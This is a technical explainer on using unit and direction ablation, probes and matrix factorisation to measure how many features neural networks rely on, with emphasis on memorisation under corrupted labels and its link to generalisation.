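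where "rest" means every unit outside K. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite the name, a low completeness score is the good one. In the five-copy network, any single unit has a faithfulness of 1 if m is accuracy, because it gives every answer correctly. Its completeness is also 1, because the other four do the same. Two high scores together are a sign of spare copies.

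Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, with sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject ("The parents are", not "is"). They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. With their better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, while the older method needed more. A ranked search therefore gives an upper limit on the number of neurons needed, which a better search may lower.

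Their count also treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two items. That is reasonable for tracing a computation, but it would inflate a count of distinct units.

The set K can be fixed for the whole task or chosen separately for each input. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) chooses it separately for each input. It studies a mixture-of-experts model, in which the neurons form groups called experts and each token passes through only some of the groups. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) by only 2.9%. Different tokens may need different neurons, so this does not show that 7.8% of the neurons are enough for everything the model does. Similarly, the network of specialists needs one unit for any single input but five for the whole task.

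The 7.8% also excludes one always-active expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not ablate. inneratom-ai calculates that including it raises the share kept to about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough for the same rise in loss.

Keeping directions works similarly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. If the columns of V are the first k of them, the network continues with

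h′(x) = μ + VVᵀ(h(x) − μ),

where μ is the mean activation vector. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, use PCA and a related method, non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations by adding non-negative parts. They vary k, plot accuracy against it and measure the area under the curve.

PCA can overestimate how many directions a classifier needs because it ranks them by variance, not by their effect on the answer. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and records the brightness of a photograph, while another has a variance of 1 and determines its class. If a researcher keeps only the top direction, the network's accuracy falls to chance. The researcher could then conclude that the network needs two directions, when the second alone is enough.

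### Training a probe

A probe is a separate classifier trained on a layer's activations h(x) while the network's parameters stay fixed. A linear probe learns weights w and a constant b so that w · h(x) + b predicts a chosen property. If it does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the layer contains that property in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

A researcher can count the features a probe needs by limiting it to k features and raising k until accuracy stops improving. A sparse probe can use only k units, which the researcher selects by ranking them or with an L1 penalty on the weights. A low-dimensional probe uses only the projections onto k directions, such as the leading PCA directions. A sparse probe trained on the penultimate layer to predict the original classes is a replacement for the network's own readout, with far fewer non-zero weights.

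The replacement readout can use information that the original ignores. Suppose we added a sixth unit equal to t to the one-unit network and gave it a readout weight of zero. A probe could predict every label from that unit, but removing the unit would not change the network's output. Probes can also miss information that the network uses. A weighted sum cannot recover whether exactly one of two units is active, though a later nonlinear layer could.

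Test examples are harder to choose when the labels are corrupted. A probe with as many weights as training examples can usually fit any labels, as the linear equations showed, so its accuracy on those examples is no evidence that the network encoded the labels. New photographs do not help, because they have no correct label when labels are assigned at random. It is probably best to train the probe on half of the network's training set and test it on the other half. The network was trained on both halves, so if it has grouped the images by their assigned labels, the probe should also be accurate on the other half.

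### Summarising many importances in one number

Single ablation gives one importance for each unit. Write them as a₁, …, aₘ, all non-negative. The participation ratio turns them into an effective number of units:

PR = (Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ².

If n units are equally important and the rest don't matter, the ratio is n. Five importances of 1 give 5²/5 = 5, while importances of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 14²/104 ≈ 1.9. Multiplying every importance by the same constant doesn't change the ratio. Rₖ in the theory of benign overfitting is the same ratio, with variances in place of importances.

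There are other ways to define an effective number. One converts importances to shares pⱼ = aⱼ/Σa and takes the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ). Another counts the units needed to reach 90% of the total. They differ most when there is a long tail of small importances:

| Importances | Participation ratio | Entropy count | Units for 90% of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
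| 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4 |
| One of 10 and a thousand of 0.01 | 4.0 | 63 | 801 |

In the last row, half the total importance comes from the thousand small units, but the participation ratio barely reflects them because it squares each unit's importance. The ratio therefore also depends on whether a researcher enters the size of each effect or its square. With squared effects, the second row's ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.1.

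No formula can correct misleading importances. In the five-copy network, the accuracy drops are all zero, so the participation ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. If the importances are average changes in score, the ratio is 5 for both the copies and the specialists, even though only the copies are interchangeable. For a single input, the specialists' ratio would be 1. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit can slightly raise accuracy for some classes, so the formula also needs a rule for negative importances.

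### What to put in place of a removed unit

Researchers usually ablate a unit by fixing its activation at zero or at its mean over some set of inputs. Morcos and colleagues compared the two on image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that using the mean damaged performance more, so they used zero in their experiments.

In language models, replacing a component's output with its mean (mean ablation) is usually found to work better than setting it to zero (zero ablation). *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive, because the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. Most language models are transformers, in which each block adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that later blocks read. Zeroing even an irrelevant block can therefore give later blocks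 inputs outside their normal range. Replacing the block's output with its mean keeps whatever the block contributes on every input.

The two findings probably reflect what is normal for the component. For example, a unit might be 0 for 90% of images and 10 for the rest. Its usual value is 0, which means its feature is absent, and it never takes its mean value of 1. Another component might output 5 on every input, and a later unit might fire only if that output is at least 3. The component carries no information, and fixing it at its mean changes nothing, but setting it to zero could change every answer, and zero ablation would then count it as essential.

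Researchers have several alternatives. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares them:

- Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value on another randomly chosen input. The replacement is realistic but not constant.
- Counterfactual ablation uses the value on a paired input in which the relevant property differs, such as a sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one. This tests that property and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
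- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance. Any damage that remains is due to losing the information and not to a badly chosen constant.

A less demanding precaution is to repeat the main experiments with a second method. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses mean ablation to check its results from zero ablation.

Replacement values that are each normal may still form an abnormal combination. After we remove four of the five copies, the total is t/5. A later unit that fires only above 0.5 would not fire, even though the information is still there. Retraining the later layers would fix this, but the result would then show whether the information is present rather than whether the original network relied on it.

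### Which accuracy and which layer

Morcos and colleagues measure training accuracy in their experiments on corrupted labels, because a network trained on random labels does no better than chance on test data. Zhou and colleagues measure accuracy on photographs the network has not seen. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give different results. For example, deleting the linear classifier's signal coordinate reduced only its accuracy on new examples. When only some labels are corrupted, plotting the clean and corrupted training examples separately is also useful, since one averaged curve could hide a sharp fall in accuracy on the memorised ones.

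Accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when an answer flips. Removing one of the five copies lowers the score by a fifth but leaves accuracy unchanged. Measuring loss or the difference between class scores would detect the change.

The result also depends on which layers the units are removed from. Morcos and colleagues removed units from every hidden layer of their MNIST network, but only from the last three layers of their larger image networks. In all three networks, they found that removing units from early layers did more damage. This may be partly because early layers are smaller. The first layers of their CIFAR-10 network have 64 units and the last have 512, so one unit is a much larger share of an early layer. Comparing two networks is safest when the researcher removes the same share of units from the same layers in both.

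### Whether neurons are the right things to count

All unit counts depend on the choice of axes. We can rotate the activation vector by any rotation matrix Q and undo the rotation before the next layer, since Qᵀ(Qh) = h. The classifier's answers stay the same, but information that was in one coordinate may now be spread across hundreds. To check whether the original axes mattered, Zhou and colleagues compared the damage from ablating real units with the damage from ablating randomly rotated directions. Removing a real unit did more harm to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction did, so the units in these image networks were not arbitrary axes. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny, so a test of that alone would barely have shown this.

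Researchers disagree about how much a single neuron in a language model means. The AI company Anthropic (2023) set out what became the standard view, that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would explain such mixtures.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most such neurons are less mixed than they look. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% have two related jobs. The remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters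 "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which could count as one job or three.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, not only at what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model helps produce the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, even though the inputs have little in common.

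If the standard view is right, counting units is a poor substitute for counting features. Removing one neuron would slightly damage several unrelated features, and it would take changes to many neurons to remove any one of them. Two networks that use the same number of features for each answer could then have different ablation curves because one represents more features per neuron.

If Cammarata is right, removing a neuron removes roughly one feature, so counting neurons is much more informative. The counts would still be hard to compare between networks of different sizes. Cammarata reports that in a small network one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in a larger one the kinds have their own neurons. The same photograph might therefore involve one car neuron in the small network and several in the larger one.

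A neuron with only one function may be one of many that share it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Their results therefore support interpreting individual neurons, but not the idea that a model relies on only a few neurons for each fact.

None of this evidence comes from networks trained on corrupted labels. A neuron that helps fit random labels may respond to images that have only their label in common. The neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts even if the network had plenty of spare neurons and no superposition.

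The answer may also differ between parts of a single model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, the hidden units inside a transformer's blocks. One reason is that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. Arora and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They needed sets about 100 times smaller when they counted MLP neurons instead of the coordinates of the blocks' outputs. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, whereas each output coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the block.

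Counting directions instead of units still leaves it unclear what counts as one feature. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a direction added to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Removing this direction in an ablation study would count as removing one feature, even though the direction's effect depends on its strength.

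## Removing units at random

Morcos and colleagues first raised the question of whether memorising networks rely on more units than others. They removed units at random from networks that had memorised different shares of their training labels, and found that those that had memorised more lost accuracy sooner. Random removal is better at exposing dependence on many units than on a few, so this result does not show that memorising networks depended on a few vital units.

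### Networks with corrupted labels

The experiments used three networks. The smallest had two hidden layers of 512 units and was trained to classify MNIST digits. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The third was a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its answer counted as correct if the right class was among its top five predictions.

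Morcos and colleagues trained several copies of each network, shuffling a different fraction of the labels each time. When they corrupted ImageNet labels, they had to turn off data augmentation, which alters each photograph slightly whenever the network sees it. Augmentation would have made the training set effectively too large for the network to memorise.

They then set more and more units to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network, they removed units only from the last three layers, which contain 1,536 of its 2,816 feature maps. They measured training accuracy, so every curve started near 100% and ended at chance.

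In all three cases, the networks trained on corrupted labels lost accuracy after fewer removals than those trained on true labels. However, a network trained with more corrupted labels sometimes kept its accuracy longer than one trained with fewer. The test is therefore better for detecting corrupted training labels than for measuring how much a network has memorised.

The noise test, which disturbs all the units at once, gave the same result for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so the difference is not limited to directions that line up with single units. But tolerance to noise doesn't measure how many directions a network relies on, because two networks that each rely on a single direction can tolerate noise differently. If one unit, equal to +1 or −1, determines the answer, noise with a standard deviation of 1 flips about 16% of answers. If the network instead averages 100 copies of that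 unit, each with its own noise, the errors largely cancel and almost no answers flip.

### Why early failure can mean many units

Suppose an answer needs k units and is lost if any one of them is missing. If a researcher removes 10% of all units at random, each unit survives with probability 0.9, so all k survive with probability about 0.9^k. This probability is 0.59 for five units and 0.00003 for 100, so the answers that need the most units are likely to fail first.

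This agrees with the prediction of Morcos and colleagues that memorising takes more directions. But they summarise the result as greater "reliance on single directions", which sounds like a network that depends on one or two units. They also write that accuracy drops faster the more a network relies on "low-dimensional activation subspaces", meaning few directions. However, a network that depended on one unit would keep its accuracy nine times out of ten when 10% of its units were removed at random.

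In this calculation, k is the number of units needed for one answer, not for the whole task. If 10% of the units are removed, about 59% of the answers survive on average, whether the memorised examples all share the same five units or each need five of their own. The averaged curve is the same in both cases, as it was for the one-unit network and the five specialists.

Spare copies complicate this further. If an answer needs k parts and the network has c copies of each, removing a fraction f of the units at random leaves the answer intact with probability about (1 − f^c)^k.

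| What an answer needs | Units involved | Survives removal of 10% | Survives removal of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part, no copies | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Five parts, no copies | 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 100 parts, no copies | 100 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| Five parts, three copies each | 15 | 0.995 | 0.51 |
| 100 parts, three copies each | 300 | 0.90 | 0.000002 |

When 10% of units are removed, an answer that depends on one irreplaceable unit looks the same as one that involves 300. So a network may be robust because it needs few units, or because it has spares for the many it needs. It may be fragile because it needs many units, or because it has fewer spares than the network it is compared with.

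Fragility might reflect small margins between class scores rather than the number of units the classifier relies on. Class scores are sums, and each removal shifts them a little. If a memorised answer scores only slightly higher than the runner-up, a small shift is enough to change the prediction. The experiments with corrupted labels do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Evidence for spare copies

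There is good evidence that some networks keep redundant copies of their features. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 such units, a random 100 were enough for nearly perfect training accuracy. On CIFAR-100, about 200 of 1,024 were enough. A linear map from a large enough subset could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly, and the remaining error looked like independent noise.

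Doimo and colleagues no longer found interchangeable subsets of units when they trained the CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. They also found none in an ImageNet network that had 8,192 units in its last hidden layer and still misclassified about 8% of its training images.

Copies would also explain a result in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), where removing two units together did more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

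Having several copies of each feature would explain the result of Morcos and colleagues only if networks that learn a rule had more copies than networks that memorise. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, give a reason to expect this in one simple case. They trained small networks on addition modulo 97, which works like adding hours on a clock with 97 hours, and replaced some of the training answers with random ones. A network can build the rule from units whose weights vary periodically with the input numbers, and it needs 49 different frequencies to do so. A network with 500 hidden units can therefore have about ten units per frequency. If half the units were removed at random, the chance of losing all ten units for a given frequency would be about one in 1,000. Doshi and colleagues argue that this redundancy protects the rule against dropped units, and that overfitted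 solutions lack this protection.

If Doimo and colleagues are right, a network that has learned the rule could be robust to losing units even though it uses most of them. The ablation curve would then reflect how many spare copies the network has, not how compact its solution is. They used true labels, so their results do not show whether image networks that memorise make fewer copies.

### Networks trained on true labels

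Corrupted labels force a network to memorise, so Morcos and colleagues also tested for the effect without them, by training 200 networks with the same architecture on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The five networks that generalised best withstood the random removal of units better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with a smaller area under the ablation curve tended to have a larger generalisation error. The networks formed distinct clusters rather than a smooth line, but the relationship also held within clusters.

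The networks differed in their starting parameters, the order of their training data, and their learning rate, which Morcos and colleagues varied to get a wide range of generalisation. Varying the learning rate makes the result harder to interpret, because a better learning rate might improve generalisation and, separately, make the network less sensitive to losing units. The two would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

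If the area tracks generalisation, it could be useful in practice, because it can be computed from the training data alone. Morcos and colleagues tried two applications. One was early stopping, which means ending training before the network overfits. In an MNIST network, the area began to fall at about the point where the test loss began to diverge from the training loss. During training, the area and the test loss had a Spearman correlation of −0.728. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.) Morcos and colleagues attribute this figure to the MNIST network in their text but to a CIFAR-10 convolutional network in the plot's caption, so it is unclear which network it describes.

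The other application was choosing training settings. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.914 between area and test accuracy. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area:

| The chosen setting was | Chosen by area | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
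| the best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| among the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| among the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen setting was about one percentage point less accurate than the best one. Choosing by area was therefore a good way to avoid bad settings, which may be all a practitioner needs, but a poor way to find the best one.

The correlation of 0.914 is not decisive, because Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, warn against both designs that Morcos and colleagues used. Training on different shares of random labels produces an unrepresentative set of networks. Varying only one or two settings is also risky, because the setting may cause the change in both the measure and the generalisation. As an example, they imagine a measure that detects how many layers a network has and is otherwise random. On their networks,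 it would reach a rank correlation of 0.36 with generalisation, but only 0.11 after averaging over comparisons in which a single setting changes at a time.

Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks, varying seven settings, and compared 40 measures. The families of measures they describe are based on properties such as parameter size and training speed, not on removing units. The most successful family was sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the parameters are disturbed. This is encouraging for ablation curves, because both test how well a network withstands damage. But *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports that every measure tested, including those that did well on average, failed completely for some kind of change to the training setup.

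*Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021) is probably the closest large test of the idea behind the ablation curve. It used 550 image networks from a public competition on predicting generalisation, all with nearly perfect training accuracy. Measures were scored by how much they added to what the training settings already reveal, which addresses the worry about learning rates. Schiff and colleagues plotted training accuracy against the size of a disturbance, applied to either the input or a hidden layer, and summarised each curve in one number. On most of the competition's tasks, this number predicted the gap between training and test accuracy better than the winning entry did. Blending one example with another was the most effective disturbance, ahead of random noise. Curves of this kind can therefore help predict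 generalisation, but the result may not hold for curves made by removing units.

Several other studies stay closer to removal, and their results are mixed:

- *AL2* (2020) used the area under the ablation curve to evaluate a penalty on activations during training, and the area agreed with the study's other tests of generalisation. But in one comparison the area was larger with the penalty even at a stage where networks with and without it performed about equally well. The area therefore responds to something besides performance.
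- *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) removes weights instead of units. It derives a bound under which a network has a smaller generalisation gap if more of its weights can go without raising the training loss. The bound is too loose to say anything about many large networks, so it is mainly a motivation for the measure.
- Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a network with 256 hidden units on addition modulo 53, and tested it with random units switched off. After about 1,000 passes through the data, when it had only begun to generalise, switching off even a small share hurt its test accuracy. After about 1,500, it was largely unaffected by losses below 20%. This fits the original finding, but a network that has only memorised already has test accuracy near zero, so the experiment does not show how fragile its memorised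 answers are.

The method of removal also matters. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, found that networks that generalise well can lose accuracy sooner if a researcher starts by removing the units most active for a class.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

Training with dropout should help a network withstand the random removal of units. Morcos and colleagues predicted that a memorising network would make only enough copies to survive the dropout rate used in training. To test this, they trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, on true labels and on fully random ones.

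At higher dropout rates, the networks with random labels took longer to train and fitted their labels less well, so dropout did discourage memorising. Those that had memorised their labels lost little accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate used in training, and soon after that their accuracy fell steeply. The networks with true labels lost much less accuracy past that point, and their dropout rate in training made little difference.

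A curve that stays flat and then falls steeply is what we would expect if each memorised answer draws on many units with a few spares, although small margins could produce a similar shape. With three copies of each part, an answer that needs 100 parts survives with probability 0.90 when 10% of units are removed, 0.45 at 20% and 0.06 at 30%. An answer that needs only five parts still survives with probability 0.87 at 30%.

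Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples, then multiplies them by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to having units removed at random than networks trained without it. They suggest this may be part of why batch normalisation helps networks generalise.

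Zhou and colleagues showed that a network can come to rely less on individual units without generalising any better. When they added batch normalisation to their place-recognition network, removing a single unit did less damage to the worst-affected class, but accuracy on new photographs stayed about the same. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer reduced the damage much more, but lowered accuracy by 2%. It also made units in the previous layer more important to particular classes, so some of the reliance had moved to that layer. These results come from removing single units, not from full ablation curves.

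In the modular addition networks, Doshi and colleagues found that dropout turned the units that memorise into units that help compute the rule. Batch normalisation left the memorising units in place but gave them smaller weights, so they contributed less to the answer. Neither result held for every architecture. In a three-layer network and a small transformer, dropout mostly produced networks that could neither generalise nor fit all their labels, and batch normalisation allowed the rule and the memorised answers to coexist.

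### Are class-selective units important?

Researchers often try to understand a network by looking for units that respond to one kind of input. Morcos and colleagues asked whether such units matter more than others. They defined the class selectivity of a unit as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

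A less selective unit can carry more information about the class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for exactly five of them has a selectivity of (1 − 4/9)/(1 + 4/9) ≈ 0.38, but it provides one bit of information because it halves the number of possible classes. A unit that is on only for trucks has a selectivity of 1 but provides about 0.47 bits on average. This helps explain why Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation lowered units' selectivity while raising the information they carried about the class.

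Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's selectivity. In the MNIST network the Spearman correlation was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. There was also no sign in the ImageNet network that selective units mattered more. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and might even be harmful, and that studying highly selective units could mislead researchers about how a network works.

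Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity did not predict a large drop in overall accuracy, but found that it did predict the largest drop on any single class. Besides the bed detector, they describe a unit that responds to waterfalls, and removing it halved accuracy on the waterfall class. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. It was right 38% of the time on networks it had not been trained on, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Both groups can be right, because a large drop on one class in 365 hardly changes the average.

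Pooling units from different layers can also make selective units look unimportant even if selectivity has no effect within any layer, because Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises with depth and that removing units from early layers does more damage. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed growing sets of units from MNIST networks and agreed that selectivity was a poor indicator overall, but found that it was positively correlated with classification performance within individual layers.

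All these studies remove units from a trained network, so removing a unit can have little effect even when what it does is important, because other units do the same thing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing selectivity during training. They subtracted α times the network's average selectivity from the loss, so training lowers selectivity when α is negative and raises it when α is positive.

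For a residual network on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell further at lower selectivity. On CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by around two percentage points. Training networks to be more selective reduced accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

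Training with the penalty could move class selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations and found that these too became less selective as the penalty grew. So these networks did not need strongly class-selective units, or equally selective combinations in their place. The selective units in an ordinary network may still be useful, because a network trained without them can learn a different solution.

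In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos found that lower selectivity made networks more robust to average-case perturbations but more vulnerable to worst-case ones.

Selective units may matter mainly while a network is learning. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracks a 50-layer residual network through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell over the next few epochs in all but the last group of layers. Suppressing selectivity from the start made the final network significantly worse, but suppressing it from the fifth epoch onwards made little difference.

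In those same groups of layers, removing units at random did more damage at every stage than removing the most selective units first. In the last group, where the network is close to its answer, the selective units mattered more. The damage from random removal stayed roughly constant throughout training, so a network can go from classifying almost nothing correctly to classifying ImageNet well without its random-removal curve changing much. This does not contradict the early-stopping result, because Ranadive and colleagues rescaled accuracy at each epoch and were not studying overfitting.

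## Keeping or removing the directions that matter most

Removing random units rarely isolates the directions a network depends on most. Collins and colleagues instead found the main directions in a layer, then tested the network with only those kept or only those removed. Networks trained on true labels needed fewer directions in their deep layers than memorising networks did. Their performance also fell more than that of memorising networks when the main directions were removed, although it had fallen less when random units were removed.

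### Factorising the activations of one class

The method starts with a batch of training images from one class. Their activations in a layer form a matrix A, with one row per image and one column per unit. In a convolutional layer, each position in an image's feature map gets its own row, so 50 images with 4 × 4 feature maps give 800 rows. These layers set negative values to zero, so A has no negative entries.

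Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates A by a product UV, where U has k columns, V has k rows, and neither has negative entries. Each row of V is a pattern of activity across the units, and U records how much of each pattern each image contains. Because no entry is negative, the patterns cannot cancel each other out. The non-negative rank of A is the smallest k for which UV can equal A exactly.

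PCA allows subtraction, so it can manage with fewer patterns. Take four images and four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Image D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Row D equals B + C − A, so three patterns are enough if they can cancel each other. If they can't, a pattern may include only units that are on in every image that uses it. Each such pattern covers at most two of the eight ones, so four patterns are needed and the non-negative rank is four.

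The rank therefore depends on which units switch on for which images. If every image switches on the same units, the layer acts as a linear map on that batch. Collins and colleagues treat a high non-negative rank as a sign that the layer is not acting linearly. A high rank doesn't prove this, because units that are on for every image can still vary independently and raise the rank.

The exact rank of A is impractical to compute, and small fluctuations would inflate it anyway. Collins and colleagues instead replaced A with its best approximation using k patterns, for a range of values of k, and measured the classifier's accuracy each time. They then computed the area under the curve of accuracy against k, which is large when a few patterns are enough for high accuracy.

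### Memorising networks need more patterns

The main experiment used 60 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten at each of six levels of label corruption. All reached 100% training accuracy. Collins and colleagues took one batch of 50 images per class and compressed one layer at a time.

In the deep layers, networks trained on more corrupted labels generally needed more patterns to recover their accuracy. Networks trained on true labels and those trained on partly corrupted labels changed in similar ways from layer to layer up to the sixth of the eleven convolutional layers. They diverged between the sixth and tenth layers, where Collins and colleagues locate the memorising. In the eleventh, all the networks grouped the images of each class together. Networks trained on fully random labels went through these stages in earlier layers, so they look like outliers in any comparison at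 a single layer.

The batches presumably grouped images by the labels used in training. If so, a batch of "ships" from a corrupted training set also contained frogs and horses, and some of the extra rank could come from the variety of the images. The similar results in the early layers suggest that this variety does not fully explain the extra rank.

Collins and colleagues also compressed the last three layers together, using NMF, PCA or random removal of units. NMF separated the levels of corruption most clearly. Random removal separated them less well, though in the order Morcos and colleagues would predict. PCA recovered good accuracy from a few directions even in memorising networks, so it was less useful for detecting memorisation. The extra features that memorisation requires are therefore much easier to see when features can only be added together, as in NMF.

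In a later thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Collins derived an upper bound on memorisation in terms of non-negative rank. The bound limits how much a network with low rank can have memorised, but a high rank does not prove memorisation.

### Networks trained on true labels

Collins and colleagues then trained 96 networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels, varying the batch size, weight decay and optimiser. The area under the NMF curve had a Pearson correlation of −0.82 with generalisation error, compared with −0.61 for random removal. The paper gives the PCA figure as "-.064", almost certainly a misprint for −0.64, because the text ranks PCA between the other two. NMF accounts for about 67% of the variance in generalisation error, and random removal for about 37%. The warning from Jiang and colleagues about varying only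 a few settings applies here too.

NMF also did well as a signal for early stopping. In three networks trained for 20 passes through the data, the test error began to rise after about the fifth pass, and the area under the NMF curve peaked almost exactly when the test loss was lowest. However, Collins and colleagues smoothed the curves over a radius of two passes, so the match is less precise than it looks. Three runs of one design are also not much evidence.

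They also applied the method to VGG-19, already trained on ImageNet, using 50 classes with 50 training images each. Classes with a larger area tended to have higher test accuracy (r = 0.78). Compressing single-class batches to a few patterns raised accuracy above that of the intact network.

Collins and colleagues attribute this gain to removing noise, but label leakage probably also contributes. With k = 1, every row becomes a multiple of one pattern, fitted to images all from the same class. This pulls an image that the network would have misclassified towards the others. The count therefore does not measure how many directions VGG-19 would need for an image of unknown class. With batches of mixed classes, accuracy recovered only when k was large.

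### Removing the top directions

To test whether the network needs these directions, Collins and colleagues subtracted the approximation and passed on only the remainder, A − UV. Networks trained on true labels lost the most accuracy, whether the directions came from NMF or PCA. Collins and colleagues present this as evidence against Morcos and colleagues' interpretation that such networks rely less on single directions.

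The plot's caption almost certainly contains a slip. It opens with the opposite claim, that these directions matter more for networks "with induced-memorization", where "with" should be "without". The caption later describes the same networks as the most robust to random removal and contrasts them with "memorizing networks", which makes sense only if the robust networks were trained on true labels. The VGG-19 result also supports this reading, since removing that network's NMF directions sharply reduced its accuracy.

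A network can be robust to losing random units but fragile to losing its main direction. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and the two classes are +1 and −1. In a network that has learned a rule, the activation vector is always +v or −v, where v is a direction spread evenly over all the units, and the readout is v. A memorising network gives each of its 900 training examples its own direction, at right angles to the others and also spread evenly over all the units. Its readout is the sum of the 900 directions, each multiplied by its example's label.

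| What is removed | Training accuracy with the rule | Training accuracy with memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| A random half of the units | 100% | about 85% |
| v, or one example's direction | 50% | about 100% |
| The readout direction | 50% | 50% |

Removing half the units halves the rule's score but doesn't change its sign. It also halves the memorised scores, from 1 to 0.5, and the 900 directions are no longer exactly at right angles. Each memorised score therefore includes interference from the other 899 examples, with a standard deviation of about 0.47, which flips about 15% of the answers.

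Both networks fail without the readout direction, because a two-class readout depends on only one direction, whatever the network has learned. In the network that learned the rule, the activations also vary most along this direction, so PCA finds it first. In the memorising network, it has about the same variance as each example's own direction, so PCA does not single it out. The removal test therefore measures whether the direction that determines the answer is also the one along which the layer's activations vary most.

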